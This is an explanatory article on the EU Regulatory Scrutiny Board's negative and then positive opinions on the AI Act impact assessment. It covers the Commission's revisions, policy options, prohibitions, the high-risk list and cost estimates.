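# The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion on the EU AI Act and the revisions around it

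## The Board's task and its first, negative opinion

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, began as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Before the Commission could put the proposal forward, the impact assessment behind it had to pass an internal quality reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (the Board). The Board rejected the report after a meeting on 16 December 2020. The responsible department rewrote it and sent it back on 23 February 2021, and the Board then approved it with one remaining demand, about the basis for its cost figures. The Board explained each decision in a short opinion (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The Commission published the finished report on 21 April 2021, the date on the cover of the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

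### What the Board judges

The report was an impact assessment, the staff document that accompanies a proposal. It describes a problem, assesses whether the EU should act on it, sets out the options, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. In 2020 the Commission's working methods called for an impact assessment whenever an initiative was likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

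The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the department that drafts a law also writes the assessment of it, and the Board saw the results that year. Departments usually compare their options in a summary table of scores. The Board often found that the scores did not match the analysis, and in those cases they tended to favour the option the department already had in mind. Other departments left key choices out of their reports because they wanted political guidance first. The Board objected that the evidence should come before the political choice, since it is meant to help politicians make it.

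Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, created the Board by decision to replace an older Impact Assessment Board (European Commission, 2015). The decision made it administratively part of the Commission's Secretariat-General but barred its members from seeking or taking instructions. The European Commission's *Publication of a vacancy for a Member of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2020) lists a chair and six other members in March 2020, three of the six from outside the Commission. All worked full-time for the Board and served a single three-year term. (The Board has since grown to nine members.) Membership was not quite complete when the AI report came up, because one outside member's mandate had ended in August 2020 and the one the Board recruited that autumn did not start until early 2021.

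The Commission wanted someone with expertise in macroeconomics, microeconomics, social policy or environment policy for the vacant Board seat. Computing and fundamental-rights law were not on the list, although the Board could ask experts for advice on a particular file. So it is not very surprising that most of the Board's comments on the AI report would make sense to someone who knew little about AI.

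The Board judges whether a report is good enough to base a decision on, not whether the decision itself is wise. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, the Board's own web page, initiatives and policy objectives are left to the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership. In its negative opinion of December 2020, the Board found that the department had not yet adequately explained its reasoning. It did not conclude that Europe should leave AI unregulated or regulate it differently.

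### The three verdicts

The Board's verdict determines whether a file can move to interservice consultation, where the Commission's other departments comment on a draft before the Commissioners adopt it. An impact assessment can receive one of three verdicts.

A *positive* opinion lets the department go ahead. It can still contain recommendations, which the department must take into account before it opens the consultation. The AI report eventually received a positive opinion.

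With a *positive opinion with reservations*, the department may also proceed, on condition that it corrects specific faults. This differs from a plain positive opinion in degree, and the European Commission's slightly later *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) explains the difference most clearly. Reservations mean the report has "important deficiencies", and the department must revise it in accordance with the Board's findings, whereas after a plain positive opinion it must take the recommendations into account and make any adjustments. In both cases the department makes the changes without returning to the Board for another opinion.

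Under the 2020 working methods, a department that received a *negative* opinion had to revise its draft and resubmit it before the initiative could proceed. Under the toolbox, the Board gives this opinion only for serious shortcomings on a number of significant issues. The toolbox sets no minimum or maximum time for resubmission, and the Board aims to respond to the new version within four weeks, usually in writing and without a second meeting.

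In 2020, an initiative could still go ahead after a second negative opinion, but only the Commission's Vice-President for Interinstitutional Relations and Foresight could approve the interservice consultation. The Commissioners would then decide whether to adopt the proposal. Going ahead with a report that the Board had found lacking also required an explanation. In 2020 the Board twice rejected the impact assessment for a law on pay transparency between men and women, but it made an exception and agreed to read a third version. It approved that version in January 2021 because the department had thoroughly rewritten it.

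### How unusual was a rejection?

Not very. The Board examined 41 impact assessments in 2020, the AI report among them, and rejected 19 on first submission, or 46%. Only 12% got a plain positive at the first attempt. Ferris, in *The Role of the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, reproduces the Board's figures for the years on either side:

| Year | Impact assessments | Negative first opinions | Negative second opinions |
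|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 | 25 (42%) | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 (43%) | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 (28%) | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 1 |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 (37%) | 4 |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 (34%) | 0 |

Excluding 2019, when the Board saw only one report, 2020 had the highest rejection rate in the table, though the 2015 rate was slightly higher at 48%. Rejected reports nearly always passed on the second try, but rarely without reservations. Departments resubmitted 15 of the 19 reports rejected in 2020 before the end of the year, and the Board gave 12 of them a positive opinion with reservations and only two a plain positive. By that standard, the AI report's final opinion was less common than its initial rejection.

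The Board blamed haste for much of the poor quality. A new Commission had taken office at the end of 2019 with ambitious deadlines, and many departments had too little time to prepare their assessments. Some submitted reports that lacked key elements, which the Board said led almost automatically to a negative opinion.

The Board's annual report describes what typically went wrong in the drafts it rejected. Departments did not explain how linked initiatives fitted together, particularly in large packages such as the digital one. They presented options that differed in legal form (a directive, a regulation, something non-binding) and neglected the content of the rules. They said too little about small firms and competitiveness. The Board made all three criticisms in its first opinion on AI.

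### The first opinion

The department submitted its draft on 18 November 2020, exactly four weeks before the meeting, which is the minimum notice in the rules of procedure that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2023) later adopted. Before each meeting the Board sends the department a checklist of preliminary remarks and questions, and in 2020 it began inviting departments to answer in writing. In its first opinion, the Board acknowledged useful additional information received ahead of the meeting and commitments to change the report, but the opinion was still negative. The published copy is undated, but the Board issued all its first-round opinions that year within three working days of the meeting, so it issued this one no later than 21 December.

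The Board named three significant shortcomings. One concerned how the proposal related to the Commission's other AI plans, especially its liability initiative. The AI Act would set requirements for AI systems to prevent harm, while liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. The two can partly substitute for each other, because a firm that expects to pay for harm already has a reason to prevent it. The draft did not make clear which part of the problem the Commission meant each instrument to solve.

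The Board also found that the draft did not discuss the precise content of the options or tie them closely enough to the problems it had identified. It considered the set of options incomplete and said the department had not explained why it discarded some alternatives. This is probably the most damaging of the three criticisms, because an impact assessment is mainly for comparing options. If the options are only legal forms, a Commissioner can choose between a binding and a voluntary scheme but learns little about what either would require.

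Last, the Board could not see how large the costs were, in relative terms, for the categories of AI that the law would regulate. It was particularly worried about fixed costs, which a firm pays regardless of how much it sells and which weigh most on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Even with the relief measures that the department planned, the Board thought it unclear whether such costs would keep SMEs out of the market. On this file, at least, the firms that the Board named were SMEs, although a critical study by LobbyControl (2023) raised doubts about the Board's possible biases towards large industries.

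The Board then told the department to revise the report and resubmit it for a final opinion. Its detailed demands fill part C of the opinion, under seven numbers. In plain words, and with the Board's numbering, the department had to:

1. Complete and rework the report, and tighten the narrative around the most relevant information and analysis.
2. Explain how the proposal fits with the liability initiative and with the revision of laws for particular sectors. Say which parts of the problem the other initiatives will handle, and why, and justify the division of work between regulation and liability.
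3. Describe what the options contain as well as their legal form, and include those considered and discarded. For the preferred option:
   - justify the choice of the four prohibited practices;
   - define high-risk AI systems clearly, and give grounds for the definition and the list;
   - do the same for the list of obligations;
   - show how anyone can reliably identify a high risk when AI systems are complex, keep adapting and behave unpredictably;
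   - consider alternatives for the prohibitions, the high-risk list and the obligations.
4. Be clearer about costs and their consequences:
   - the scale of the fixed costs for regulated applications;
   - the effect of high costs on how the market develops and who is in it;
   - the costs for public authorities that have to draw up evolving lists of risk-rated products;
   - how a changing list of high-risk products can be compatible with legal certainty;
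   - whether the level of costs alters the best balance between regulation and liability;
   - whether costs could shut SMEs out of certain markets;
   - the risk that developers will build some high-risk applications outside Europe;
   - lessons from other countries, with the United States, China and South Korea as examples.
5. Explain what reliable testing of innovative AI means and where the limits of experimenting lie. Clarify how regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, can lighten the burden on SMEs given the autonomous dynamics of AI.
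6. Make better use of the stakeholder consultation. Reflect the views of different groups, including SMEs and relevant minorities of opinion, and discuss them in a more balanced way throughout.
7. Make clear what success would look like, and specify monitoring arrangements and indicators.

The seven demands are not equally important. Demands 2, 3 and 4 spell out the three shortcomings behind the rejection, in the same order. The Board did not list testing, consultation or monitoring among its grounds, so weak answers on those points would presumably have mattered less. Demand 1 is also in tension with the rest, because it calls for a more focused report while nearly all of the other six call for more material.

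The demands also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can see whether the final report contains a section on discarded options or a set of indicators, but two careful readers could disagree about whether it discusses stakeholders "in a more balanced way". Demand 3 contains the opinion's hardest and most AI-specific question, which is how to decide what belongs on a legal list of high-risk systems. Such a list assumes that someone can identify those systems in advance, yet the draft itself named complexity, continuous adaptation and unpredictability as causes of the problem. A department could answer with a paragraph or with a method, and either would count as a response.

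The list is also incomplete, because the Board sent some technical comments directly to the department and did not include them in the published opinion.

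## What the Commission changed before resubmitting

The Board issued its negative opinion on 18 December 2020, two days after the meeting. The department responsible, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, took a little over nine weeks to submit a new version. It later listed its changes in a table in the first annex to the final report, with the Board's comments in one column and the department's replies in the other.

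In that table the department describes its own changes, so each reply needs checking against the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). That check is limited because the Board read drafts from November and February, while the published text dates from April. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board warns that the draft it examined may differ from the final version. The table also ends with a reply to the second opinion, so the department was still editing after the Board had finished. The European Commission's publication page, *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), offers only the assessment, its annex and the executive summary for download, and neither draft. One part of the resubmitted draft is public, because the Board attached the draft's tables of costs and benefits to the second opinion.

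An improvement in the April text may therefore have been made before or after the resubmission. Gaps in that text are better evidence of what the resubmitted draft lacked, since the department is unlikely to have fixed a problem in February and then removed the fix.

Demand 1 was for a more complete and tighter report. The department replied that it had streamlined the text and focused it on key information, and it also mentioned several new tables and annexes. The final report runs to 90 pages before the glossary, with about 50 more of annexes. It is presumably more complete than the draft, but nobody can tell whether it is tighter without seeing the November version.

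### Liability and product safety

Demand 2 was to explain what the AI Act, liability rules and product safety laws would each do, and why. The department replied that it had reworked the introduction and several other sections to show that the three initiatives complement each other.

The final report clearly distinguishes the AI Act, which is meant to prevent harm, from liability rules, which compensate for it, and product safety laws, which cover the product as a whole. For instance, if a manufacturer builds an AI system into a machine, the AI Act would govern the AI system, and the revised Machinery Directive could set rules for integrating it safely.

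An annex covers the product laws one by one, which is the sort of detail the Board had asked for. For 12 of them, on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the new requirements would apply directly, and the bodies that already check those products would check the AI too. For another seven, mostly on vehicles, aircraft and trains, the EU would only have to take the requirements into account when it next amended or implemented the law.

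The justification is less complete. The European Commission argues that only the AI Act and new liability rules together can fully deliver legal certainty and a single market for trustworthy AI, and that the prospect of paying damages gives firms another reason to comply. It does not compare this with an arrangement that relies more on stricter liability and less on regulation. Among its demands on costs, the Board had also asked whether the level of costs should change the balance between the two, but the department's reply to that demand does not address the question.

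The Commission expected to propose liability rules by early 2022, and the department in charge sent its impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in March 2022. The Board gave it a positive opinion with reservations and again found the options incomplete. It also wanted the report to take better account of the AI Act, since a law that reduces the risk of damage should reduce the need for compensation. In December 2020, when it was reviewing the AI Act, the Board had already asked how the Act and the liability rules would fit together.

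The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025, it announced in its work programme for that year that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU had by then adopted part of the liability plan, a revised Product Liability Directive. The withdrawn proposal was meant to ease the burden of proof for victims who have to show that somebody was at fault. In 2021, the Commission had reasoned that the AI Act could not fully solve the problem without new liability rules, and the EU has adopted only some of them.

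### The options and the discarded alternatives

The Board complained that the options described legal forms but gave little detail on content. The department replied that it had rewritten all the options in detail, linked them to the problems, and added alternatives, explaining why it rejected them.

The final report builds most of its options from the same five requirements. Four cover data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight, and the fifth covers accuracy, robustness and security together.

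- **Option 1** is a voluntary EU label. Providers who sign up must meet the five requirements, and authorities can penalise them for false claims.
- **Option 2** is a series of separate laws for particular uses of AI, each with its own definitions and enforcement. It includes some outright bans.
- **Option 3** is a single law. It takes over the bans from option 2, makes the five requirements mandatory for high-risk AI systems, and otherwise asks only that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake.
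- **Option 3+**, the preferred option, adds voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.
- **Option 4** applies the mandatory rules of option 3 to every AI system, whatever the risk.

The Commission explained the scope, obligations, enforcement and responsible authorities for each option. This answered the Board's central complaint, because a Commissioner could now see what each option would require.

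The range of choice is still narrower than five options suggest. Option 3+ is option 3 with an addition, and option 4 is option 3 without the risk filter. Even the voluntary label uses the same requirements, so the options differ mainly in who has to meet them. In *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) reviewed the European Parliament's appraisals of 143 impact assessments and found that a number of the assessments also limited the range by building options around each other.

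The Commission made the real decisions about content within the options. In a section headed "Options discarded at an early stage", it states that it discarded no options from the outset, and then gives a table of these smaller choices. The table's 11 rows list each selected solution beside the alternatives, with page numbers, but readers have to go back through the chapter for the reasons.

The revised impact assessment gives most of the Commission's reasons, though many are brief. The Commission rejected a definition of AI tied to one technology, such as machine learning, because it could distort the market and would soon be out of date. It left out environmental and social well-being as a requirement because it found the idea too vague for a legal act. Well-being can still go into the voluntary codes of conduct in some form, which is a fairly easy way to accommodate the people who had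 asked for it.

### An example: the prohibitions

The Board had asked for "a firm justification" of the four prohibited practices in the draft, and for possible alternatives. The department replied that it had now explained and justified the bans and had considered others that civil society organisations wanted. The final report does contain both, as follows:

| Practice | Decision | The Commission's reason |
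|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people subliminally, or exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Ban | Algorithms have a growing power to influence choices without people noticing, which interferes with personal autonomy |
| General-purpose social scoring by public authorities, meaning large-scale rating of people's trustworthiness that leads to bad treatment in unrelated areas | Ban | It would unduly restrict rights and conflict with democracy, equality and dignity |
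| Certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places | Ban | Their effect on fundamental rights is unacceptable |
| All remote biometric identification in public places | No ban | A total ban would rule out justified security uses, for example against an imminent terrorist threat |
| Profiling and micro-targeting of voters and consumers | No ban | The proposed Digital Services Act deals with it, and data protection and consumer law already apply |
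| Predictive policing; AI in allocating social benefits, in border and migration control, and in assessing individuals in criminal cases | No ban | The new requirements would make these uses acceptable, and they can be beneficial |

If manipulation and exploitation are counted separately, there are four bans, which matches the Board's number. Without the draft, one cannot be sure they are the same four bans.

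The Commission gives reasons as well as a list, but their quality varies a lot. Its case on micro-targeting is specific because it names the laws that would address the problem without a ban. Its reasoning in the last row is much weaker. Predictive policing, where police use software to forecast crime, has little in common with a system that decides on benefit claims, but the Commission dismisses the calls to ban them in the same two sentences. It expects requirements for transparency, non-discrimination, accuracy and human oversight to be enough for both. In a footnote, it adds that AI could help authorities allocate scarce resources and might even reduce the bias of human decisions.

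The Commission's own evidence makes its preference for safeguards over a ban harder to accept without more argument. In the annex on high-risk systems, it finds that predictive policing and related uses can cause very severe harm, that people cannot opt out of them, that the harm is hard to reverse and that existing law offers insufficient remedies. The Commission may still be right that safeguards are better, but it offers no test for when they stop being enough, and the words "on what basis" in the Board's demand seem to call for one.

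The scope of two of the bans is also unclear. In its chapter on options, the European Commission does not specify which uses of biometric identification it would prohibit, so readers have to infer them from the conditions on the uses it would allow. It limits the social scoring ban to public authorities without explaining in that chapter why private companies may do the same. To support that ban, it cites a request from more than 60 non-governmental organisations, but their open letter also asked for a ban on predictive policing, which the Commission rejects a few lines later.

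The department clearly did more than add a table, but it only partly answered the Board on the prohibitions. It explained why each banned practice is bad, but explained much less well why the prohibitions stop where they do.

### The high-risk list and the obligations

The final report classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. An AI system that is a safety component of a product is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. The reasoning is that the product law already covers the risk assessment. For all other systems, the Commission sets out ten criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether they can opt out, whether the outcome can be reversed, and whether existing law already offers protection.

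The department says it applied the criteria to a large pool of uses, starting with 132 collected by the International Organization for Standardization. Nine groups came out of this exercise:

- remote biometric identification in public places
- the dispatch of emergency services
- essential infrastructure such as water and electricity
- education
- recruitment and the management of workers
- credit scoring
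- social benefits
- policing, migration and border control
- assistance to judges

The annex lists the possible harms, the most relevant criteria and some sources for each group. The evidence is uneven. For recruitment, the department cites several studies of hiring software and an Italian court decision about the delivery firm Deliveroo, but for emergency dispatch it cites two sources, one of which describes a system for simulating earthquakes. The Commission admits that robust evidence of harm from AI is scarce.

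Readers also cannot repeat the exercise, because the annex contains no scores or weights and no list of the uses that failed. The department says only that those uses caused no relevant harm, or that the harm was not probable or severe enough. It gives individual reasons for a few exclusions because the European Parliament had wanted those uses on the list. The Commission left out algorithmic trading, for example, because detailed rules for it already existed.

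The Board's most difficult question was how to identify high risks reliably. The department replied only by asserting that a method based on the severity and likelihood of harm is appropriate. The report contains a better answer, although the department does not present it as one. Many of the criteria concern the situation in which people use a system. For example, judging whether someone can opt out of a decision does not require understanding how the software reached it. For systems that keep learning, the provider would have to document planned changes in advance, and substantial changes beyond those would require a new assessment. The likelihood of harm remains hard to estimate, so the report only partly meets this part of the Board's demand.

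The department did better on the obligations, discussing four alternatives and giving reasons for rejecting each. One was to require outside checks for all high-risk systems. The Commission preferred to let most providers of stand-alone systems check their own, partly because expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. Another was a separate assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which the Council of Europe and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended. The Commission considered it unnecessary because users would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which "could be interpreted broadly". This argument depends heavily on a broad interpretation that isn't guaranteed, but readers can at least evaluate it.

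The Board had also asked how a changing list can be compatible with legal certainty. The Commission answered that it could amend the list itself, within limits fixed in the law. (The department's table cites point (c) of the relevant section, but the answer is under point (b).) Each amendment would need evidence, expert advice, a broad consultation and its own impact assessment, and firms would get time to adapt. The alternative was to let each provider decide whether its system was high-risk. The Commission acknowledged that this might catch uses that its own list missed, but thought it would leave firms unsure whether the law applied to them. It conceded that its own approach would not provide absolute legal certainty either.

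### Lessons from other countries

Among its demands on costs, the Board also asked for lessons from the United States, China and South Korea on matters such as trust, uptake and liability. This request got one of the poorest responses. The department added an annex on developments abroad, which describes initiatives in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and New Zealand. The annex mentions China only in passing, as a country less eager to regulate, and does not mention South Korea.

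The annex falls well short of answering the Board's question. Most of its entries describe what a government has adopted or proposed but not what resulted, though some of the measures were too new to have results. The Commission does draw on foreign examples elsewhere, and its rule for systems that keep learning follows an idea from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Testing, consultation and monitoring

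Demand 5 concerned testing and regulatory sandboxes. In the final report, firms could test a system for a limited time, under a specific plan and direct supervision. They would get no exemption from the law, but authorities could use their discretion in applying it, for instance in deciding whether a system is accurate enough for its purpose. If a test revealed a significant risk, the firm would have to fix it at once or suspend the system. The department expects SMEs to benefit from cheaper legal advice and faster entry to the market.

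The department answered the question about limits but mostly left the one about reliability unanswered. The Commission's section on sandboxes does not say what would make a test reliable. An AI system can pass a test and then change in use, which is presumably why the Board mentioned AI's "autonomous dynamics".

The department added breakdowns of stakeholder views by group, and the final report has boxes of consultation results throughout. These results come mainly from a 2020 public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, on the Commission's White Paper, an earlier discussion document on AI policy. The boxes include disagreements. For example, 51% of SMEs wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk systems and 21% were against, while more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

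The Board had also wanted a balanced discussion of these views, and the report is less convincing on that point. Among all respondents, 42.5% supported limiting the requirements to high-risk systems and 30.6% had doubts, and the Commission adopted the limit. A voluntary label for other systems had more support, with 50.5% finding it useful and 34% disagreeing, yet the Commission cites "mixed reactions" as one reason for dropping it. Its other reasons, including the cost to SMEs and possible confusion with the existing CE mark on products, may well be good enough. Still, the Commission treats divided opinion as a problem only for the option it did not prefer.

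The Board's last demand was that the Commission define success and explain how it would measure it. In the final report, the Commission defined success as AI that causes no violations of fundamental rights or physical harm to people, and European AI that becomes a reference for the world. It listed ten provisional indicators, including serious incidents, investment, the share of companies using AI, product recalls and public trust. The Commission would publish an evaluation five years after the law starts to apply.

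That meets the Board's demand as written, but the indicators have no targets and could mislead. The Commission treats fewer incidents and recalls as better outcomes, although both numbers could rise simply because providers report honestly and authorities do their job. Including a monitoring plan was also common, since Anglmayer and colleagues found monitoring provisions in 96% of the reports they reviewed.

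### The European Parliament's appraisals

The European Parliamentary Research Service routinely appraises the Commission's impact assessments for members of the Parliament. According to a *Topical Digest*, Hubert Dalli wrote the service's initial appraisal of the AI Act impact assessment in July 2021, analysing the assessment's strengths and weaknesses.

The 2025 review by Anglmayer and colleagues draws on appraisals of this kind from the whole 2019–2024 term. The reviewers rate reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), but their summary gives averages instead of a score for each file. Reports from 2021 averaged 3.3, which is in the "satisfactory" range but slightly below the average of 3.5 for the whole term.

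Departments' use of the Board's comments was one of the weaker areas, also averaging 3.3. Many final reports incorporated the comments only in part, as the AI report did on several points. Reports that incorporated them fully scored higher overall, at 3.7 against 3.3 for those that did so in part. This does not prove that following the Board's advice improves a report, because a department with enough time and staff will probably both follow the advice and write a good report.

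## The second opinion and its publication

The Board received the resubmitted draft on 23 February 2021 and approved it about four weeks later without meeting the department again. The second opinion has "Written procedure" where the date of a meeting would normally be. In the written procedure described in the Board's 2023 rules, the chair sends the members the documents and a draft decision, and they reply by a deadline with their agreement, disagreement or comments. The chair or any two members can stop the procedure and call a meeting, but evidently nobody did so here.

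The Board took nearly the full four weeks it allows itself to deliver its second opinion on the AI report. In 2020 it took less than three weeks on average for resubmitted files, and sometimes less than two when the Commission was about to adopt the proposal.

### The remaining fault

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion was "POSITIVE". The Board noted substantial changes and significant improvements, and said the department had clarified how the AI Act would interact with other initiatives and what the options contained. Those had been two of the three grounds for the rejection in December. The Board was still not satisfied on the third, which was cost.

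In December the Board could not tell how large the costs were for the regulated systems. The February draft gave cost levels, but the Board found that the department had neither clearly justified them nor given their sources. It was therefore still hard to judge whether fixed costs would keep SMEs out of the market, and the Board now had the same worry about new entrants.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board described this pattern in its annual report for 2020. It found that rejected reports improved most in their descriptive parts, such as the context and problem definition, while the analysis of impacts was among the hardest parts to improve. A department can explain how two laws fit together by rewriting a chapter, but it needs data and a method to support a cost estimate.

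The Board did not comment on the department's other answers, such as those on the prohibitions, testing or how to identify high risks. This does not mean it found them all convincing. For example, it seems to have dropped its request for lessons from South Korea, which the final report never discusses.

The Board asked the department to add three things:

- the method and sources for its cost calculations, in the relevant annex
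- a detailed discussion of where and why its costs differed from those in the supporting study, which the Commission had commissioned from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone
- a better discussion of how the fixed costs and the planned support would together affect SMEs, including new entrants. The support consisted of lower fees for conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the requirements), advice, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes.

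The Board's most revealing request was that the department better explain why it had departed from the cost estimates in the supporting study, which the Commission had commissioned. The Board did not ask it to return to the study's figures. The department may have had good reasons for the changes, since contractors make mistakes and policies change while a study is under way. But without those reasons, a reader cannot tell whether the department was correcting the estimates or choosing more convenient ones.

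The request about SMEs is harder to meet than it looks because a list of support measures does not show how much a small firm would still have to pay. Lower fees reduce the cost of an outside check but not the cost of meeting the requirements. Advice and sandboxes might reduce the cost of meeting the requirements, by an amount that depends on the firm. However, the Board asked only for a better discussion, so the department could respond without calculating a net cost.

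### What the department had to do next

The Board concluded that the department "may proceed with the initiative" but "must take these recommendations into account before launching the interservice consultation". The condition was mainly about timing, because the other departments were supposed to comment on a report that already reflected the Board's advice.

The duty is only to take the recommendations into account, so a department that seriously considered a recommendation and then followed it only in part could plausibly say it had complied.

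Under the 2023 rules, the Board's opinion on a resubmitted draft is normally final. The Board does not then check compliance in a way that could stop the file. It scores the quality of reports again at interservice consultation, but it uses the scores to measure whether its scrutiny improves reports in general. Its annual report gives averages for groups of files and mentions no consequence for a department whose report still falls short.

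The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion goes with the report to the interservice consultation and then to the Commissioners, so another department could object that the cost annex still lacked sources. This safeguard is weaker than a third review, because the other departments have their own interests in the proposal and no duty to enforce the Board's advice.

### Comparison with the Digital Markets Act

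The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, shows what a positive opinion with reservations looks like. The Board rejected its impact assessment in November 2020 and approved a second version, also by written procedure, in December. The two second opinions compare as follows:

| | AI Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted | 23 February 2021 | 6 December 2020 |
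| Board's second opinion | By 22 March 2021 | 10 December 2020 |
| Verdict | Positive | Positive with reservations |
| Remaining faults | One aspect that the report "should further improve" | Two "significant shortcomings" |
| Numbered points to improve | 1 | 6 |
| Before interservice consultation | Take the recommendations into account | Revise the report in accordance with the Board's findings |

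The Board evidently thought that the faults in the Digital Markets Act report were more serious than those in the AI Act report. It had used the phrase "significant shortcomings" when it rejected both reports, and used it again for the Digital Markets Act in December. That report still did not fully justify which platform services the law would cover, or adequately define some of the measures in the options. The Board also wanted the department to show that numerical thresholds were a reliable way to decide which companies the law should apply to. The closest equivalent for the AI Act would have been continuing doubts about the high-risk list.

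One could still argue that the AI report deserved a reservation. The Board had earlier rejected it partly over the possible effect of costs on SMEs, and still found that effect difficult to judge. The Board did not explain why it chose the milder verdict. Perhaps it thought the department already had the figures and the study, and only needed to show how they were connected.

Despite the stricter wording, the department working on the Digital Markets Act had at most three weeks to revise its report and consult its colleagues, because the Commission proposed that act before the end of 2020. The department working on the AI Act had about a month.

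### The tables of benefits and costs

The Board attached two tables from the resubmitted draft to its second opinion, covering the preferred option, option 3+. It said only that it "notes" the estimates, which is not an endorsement. The table of benefits contains no amounts:

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
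| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

A note under the table explains the two labels. "Not quantifiable" means that a calculation is impossible, and the department gives the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example. "Not directly quantifiable" means that someone could in theory calculate the benefit with much more data or many assumptions.

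The table of costs does contain figures:

| Cost | Who pays | One-off | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Businesses | €6,000–7,000 per application | €5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | Businesses | €3,000–7,500 per application | None given |
| Audit of the quality management system (a firm's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) | Businesses | €1,000–2,000 per day | €300 per hour to renew |
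| Supervisory authorities | Public administrations | None given | 1–25 full-time posts per member state, and 5 at EU level |

The two tables cannot show whether the law's benefits exceed its costs, because they give amounts only for the costs. The department had a reasonable case for not putting a price on fundamental rights. Its case for not estimating uptake is weaker, because it wrote in its own note that an estimate is possible in principle. The Board did not object to either omission.

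The department behind the Digital Markets Act did make such estimates. It expected the law to increase annual income in the EU by €12 billion to €23 billion and cross-border online trade by €450 billion to €1.76 trillion after ten years. The top of the trade estimate is nearly four times the bottom, and the whole range assumes that the law completely removes the barriers between national markets. The Board asked the department to better explain the limits of its methods. Numbers therefore do not necessarily make a benefits table more informative, although they at least give critics assumptions to challenge.

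The cost table gives rates for audits but not the number of days or hours an audit takes, so the rates are of little use. They also look inconsistent, since eight hours at the renewal rate would cost €2,400, more than the highest daily rate for the original audit. The table does not show how often the recurrent costs recur, and it does not separate firms that supply AI from firms that use it. The total is only in the executive summary, where the European Commission estimates compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

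Even so, the figures show why the Board kept raising fixed costs. A firm that pays the one-off costs of both compliance and verification spends between €9,000 and €14,500 on one application, before any audit of its quality management system. A firm with 1,000 customers would need to recover at most €14.50 from each, while a new entrant with ten customers would need to recover at least €900 from each. Whether these costs would keep firms out of the market depends on what the firms earn, which the table does not show.

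The final report contains the same two tables with the same figures. So if the department improved its account of the costs after the second opinion, it did so by explaining these estimates without changing them.

### What the Commission published

Under the Board's rules, an opinion on an impact assessment becomes public only once the Commission has adopted the proposal. The December rejection therefore remained an internal document until the following April. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a note prepared for the law's final adoption, gives 21 April 2021 as the day the Commission submitted its proposal. Four sets of documents belong together:

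| Number | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|
| COM(2021) 206 | The proposed law, with an explanatory memorandum at the front | 21 April 2021 |
| SWD(2021) 84 | The impact assessment, with the report in one part and the annexes in another | 21 April 2021 |
| SWD(2021) 85 | The executive summary of the impact assessment | 21 April 2021 |
| SEC(2021) 167 | The Board's two opinions | 22 March 2021 |

The file with the opinions is easy to misread because its cover refers to a single "opinion" and the positive one comes first, with the tables attached. The negative opinion from December follows on the fourth page. The file is also easy to miss because it cannot be downloaded from the European Commission's web page for the impact assessment.

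The sources give slightly different dates for the Board's approval. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* dates the positive opinion to 21 March 2021, a Sunday. The cover of the file is dated Monday 22 March, and the Austrian parliament's register entry for the Regulatory Scrutiny Board file gives that day as its date of creation. The published copies of the two opinions carry no date or signature that could settle the matter.

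The cover date doesn't establish when the Board finished the AI opinion. The Board's chair signed the second opinion on the Digital Markets Act on 10 December 2020, but the cover of the published version is dated 19 January 2021. The Board may have finished the AI opinion on the Sunday, or the memorandum may contain a mistake, so "by 22 March" is the safest description. The resubmission date is also uncertain, since the department gives 22 February and the Board gives 23 February. The Board met its four-week target whichever of these dates are correct.

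A more important discrepancy is that the European Commission says in the memorandum that the Board's opinions are in the first annex to the impact assessment, but the department's table there quotes only the second opinion's recommendation. The table leaves out the verdict and the finding that the effect on SMEs was difficult to judge. Readers have to open the separate file containing the opinion to see how much doubt remained.

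The public record lacks the two drafts, the technical comments that the Board sent directly to the department in December, the checklist it prepared for the meeting and any written answers from the department. The checklists probably contain a good deal of criticism that the opinions do not. According to its annual report, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board raised the fit between related initiatives in 36 of its checklists on impact assessments in 2020, but in only 15 of its opinions. The Board described how it chose which points to include in an opinion only for remarks about COVID-19, which it included when it considered the weakness critical to the report as a whole. It may therefore have had more to say about costs in the AI report than the few sentences it published.

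## How the final report justified its cost figures

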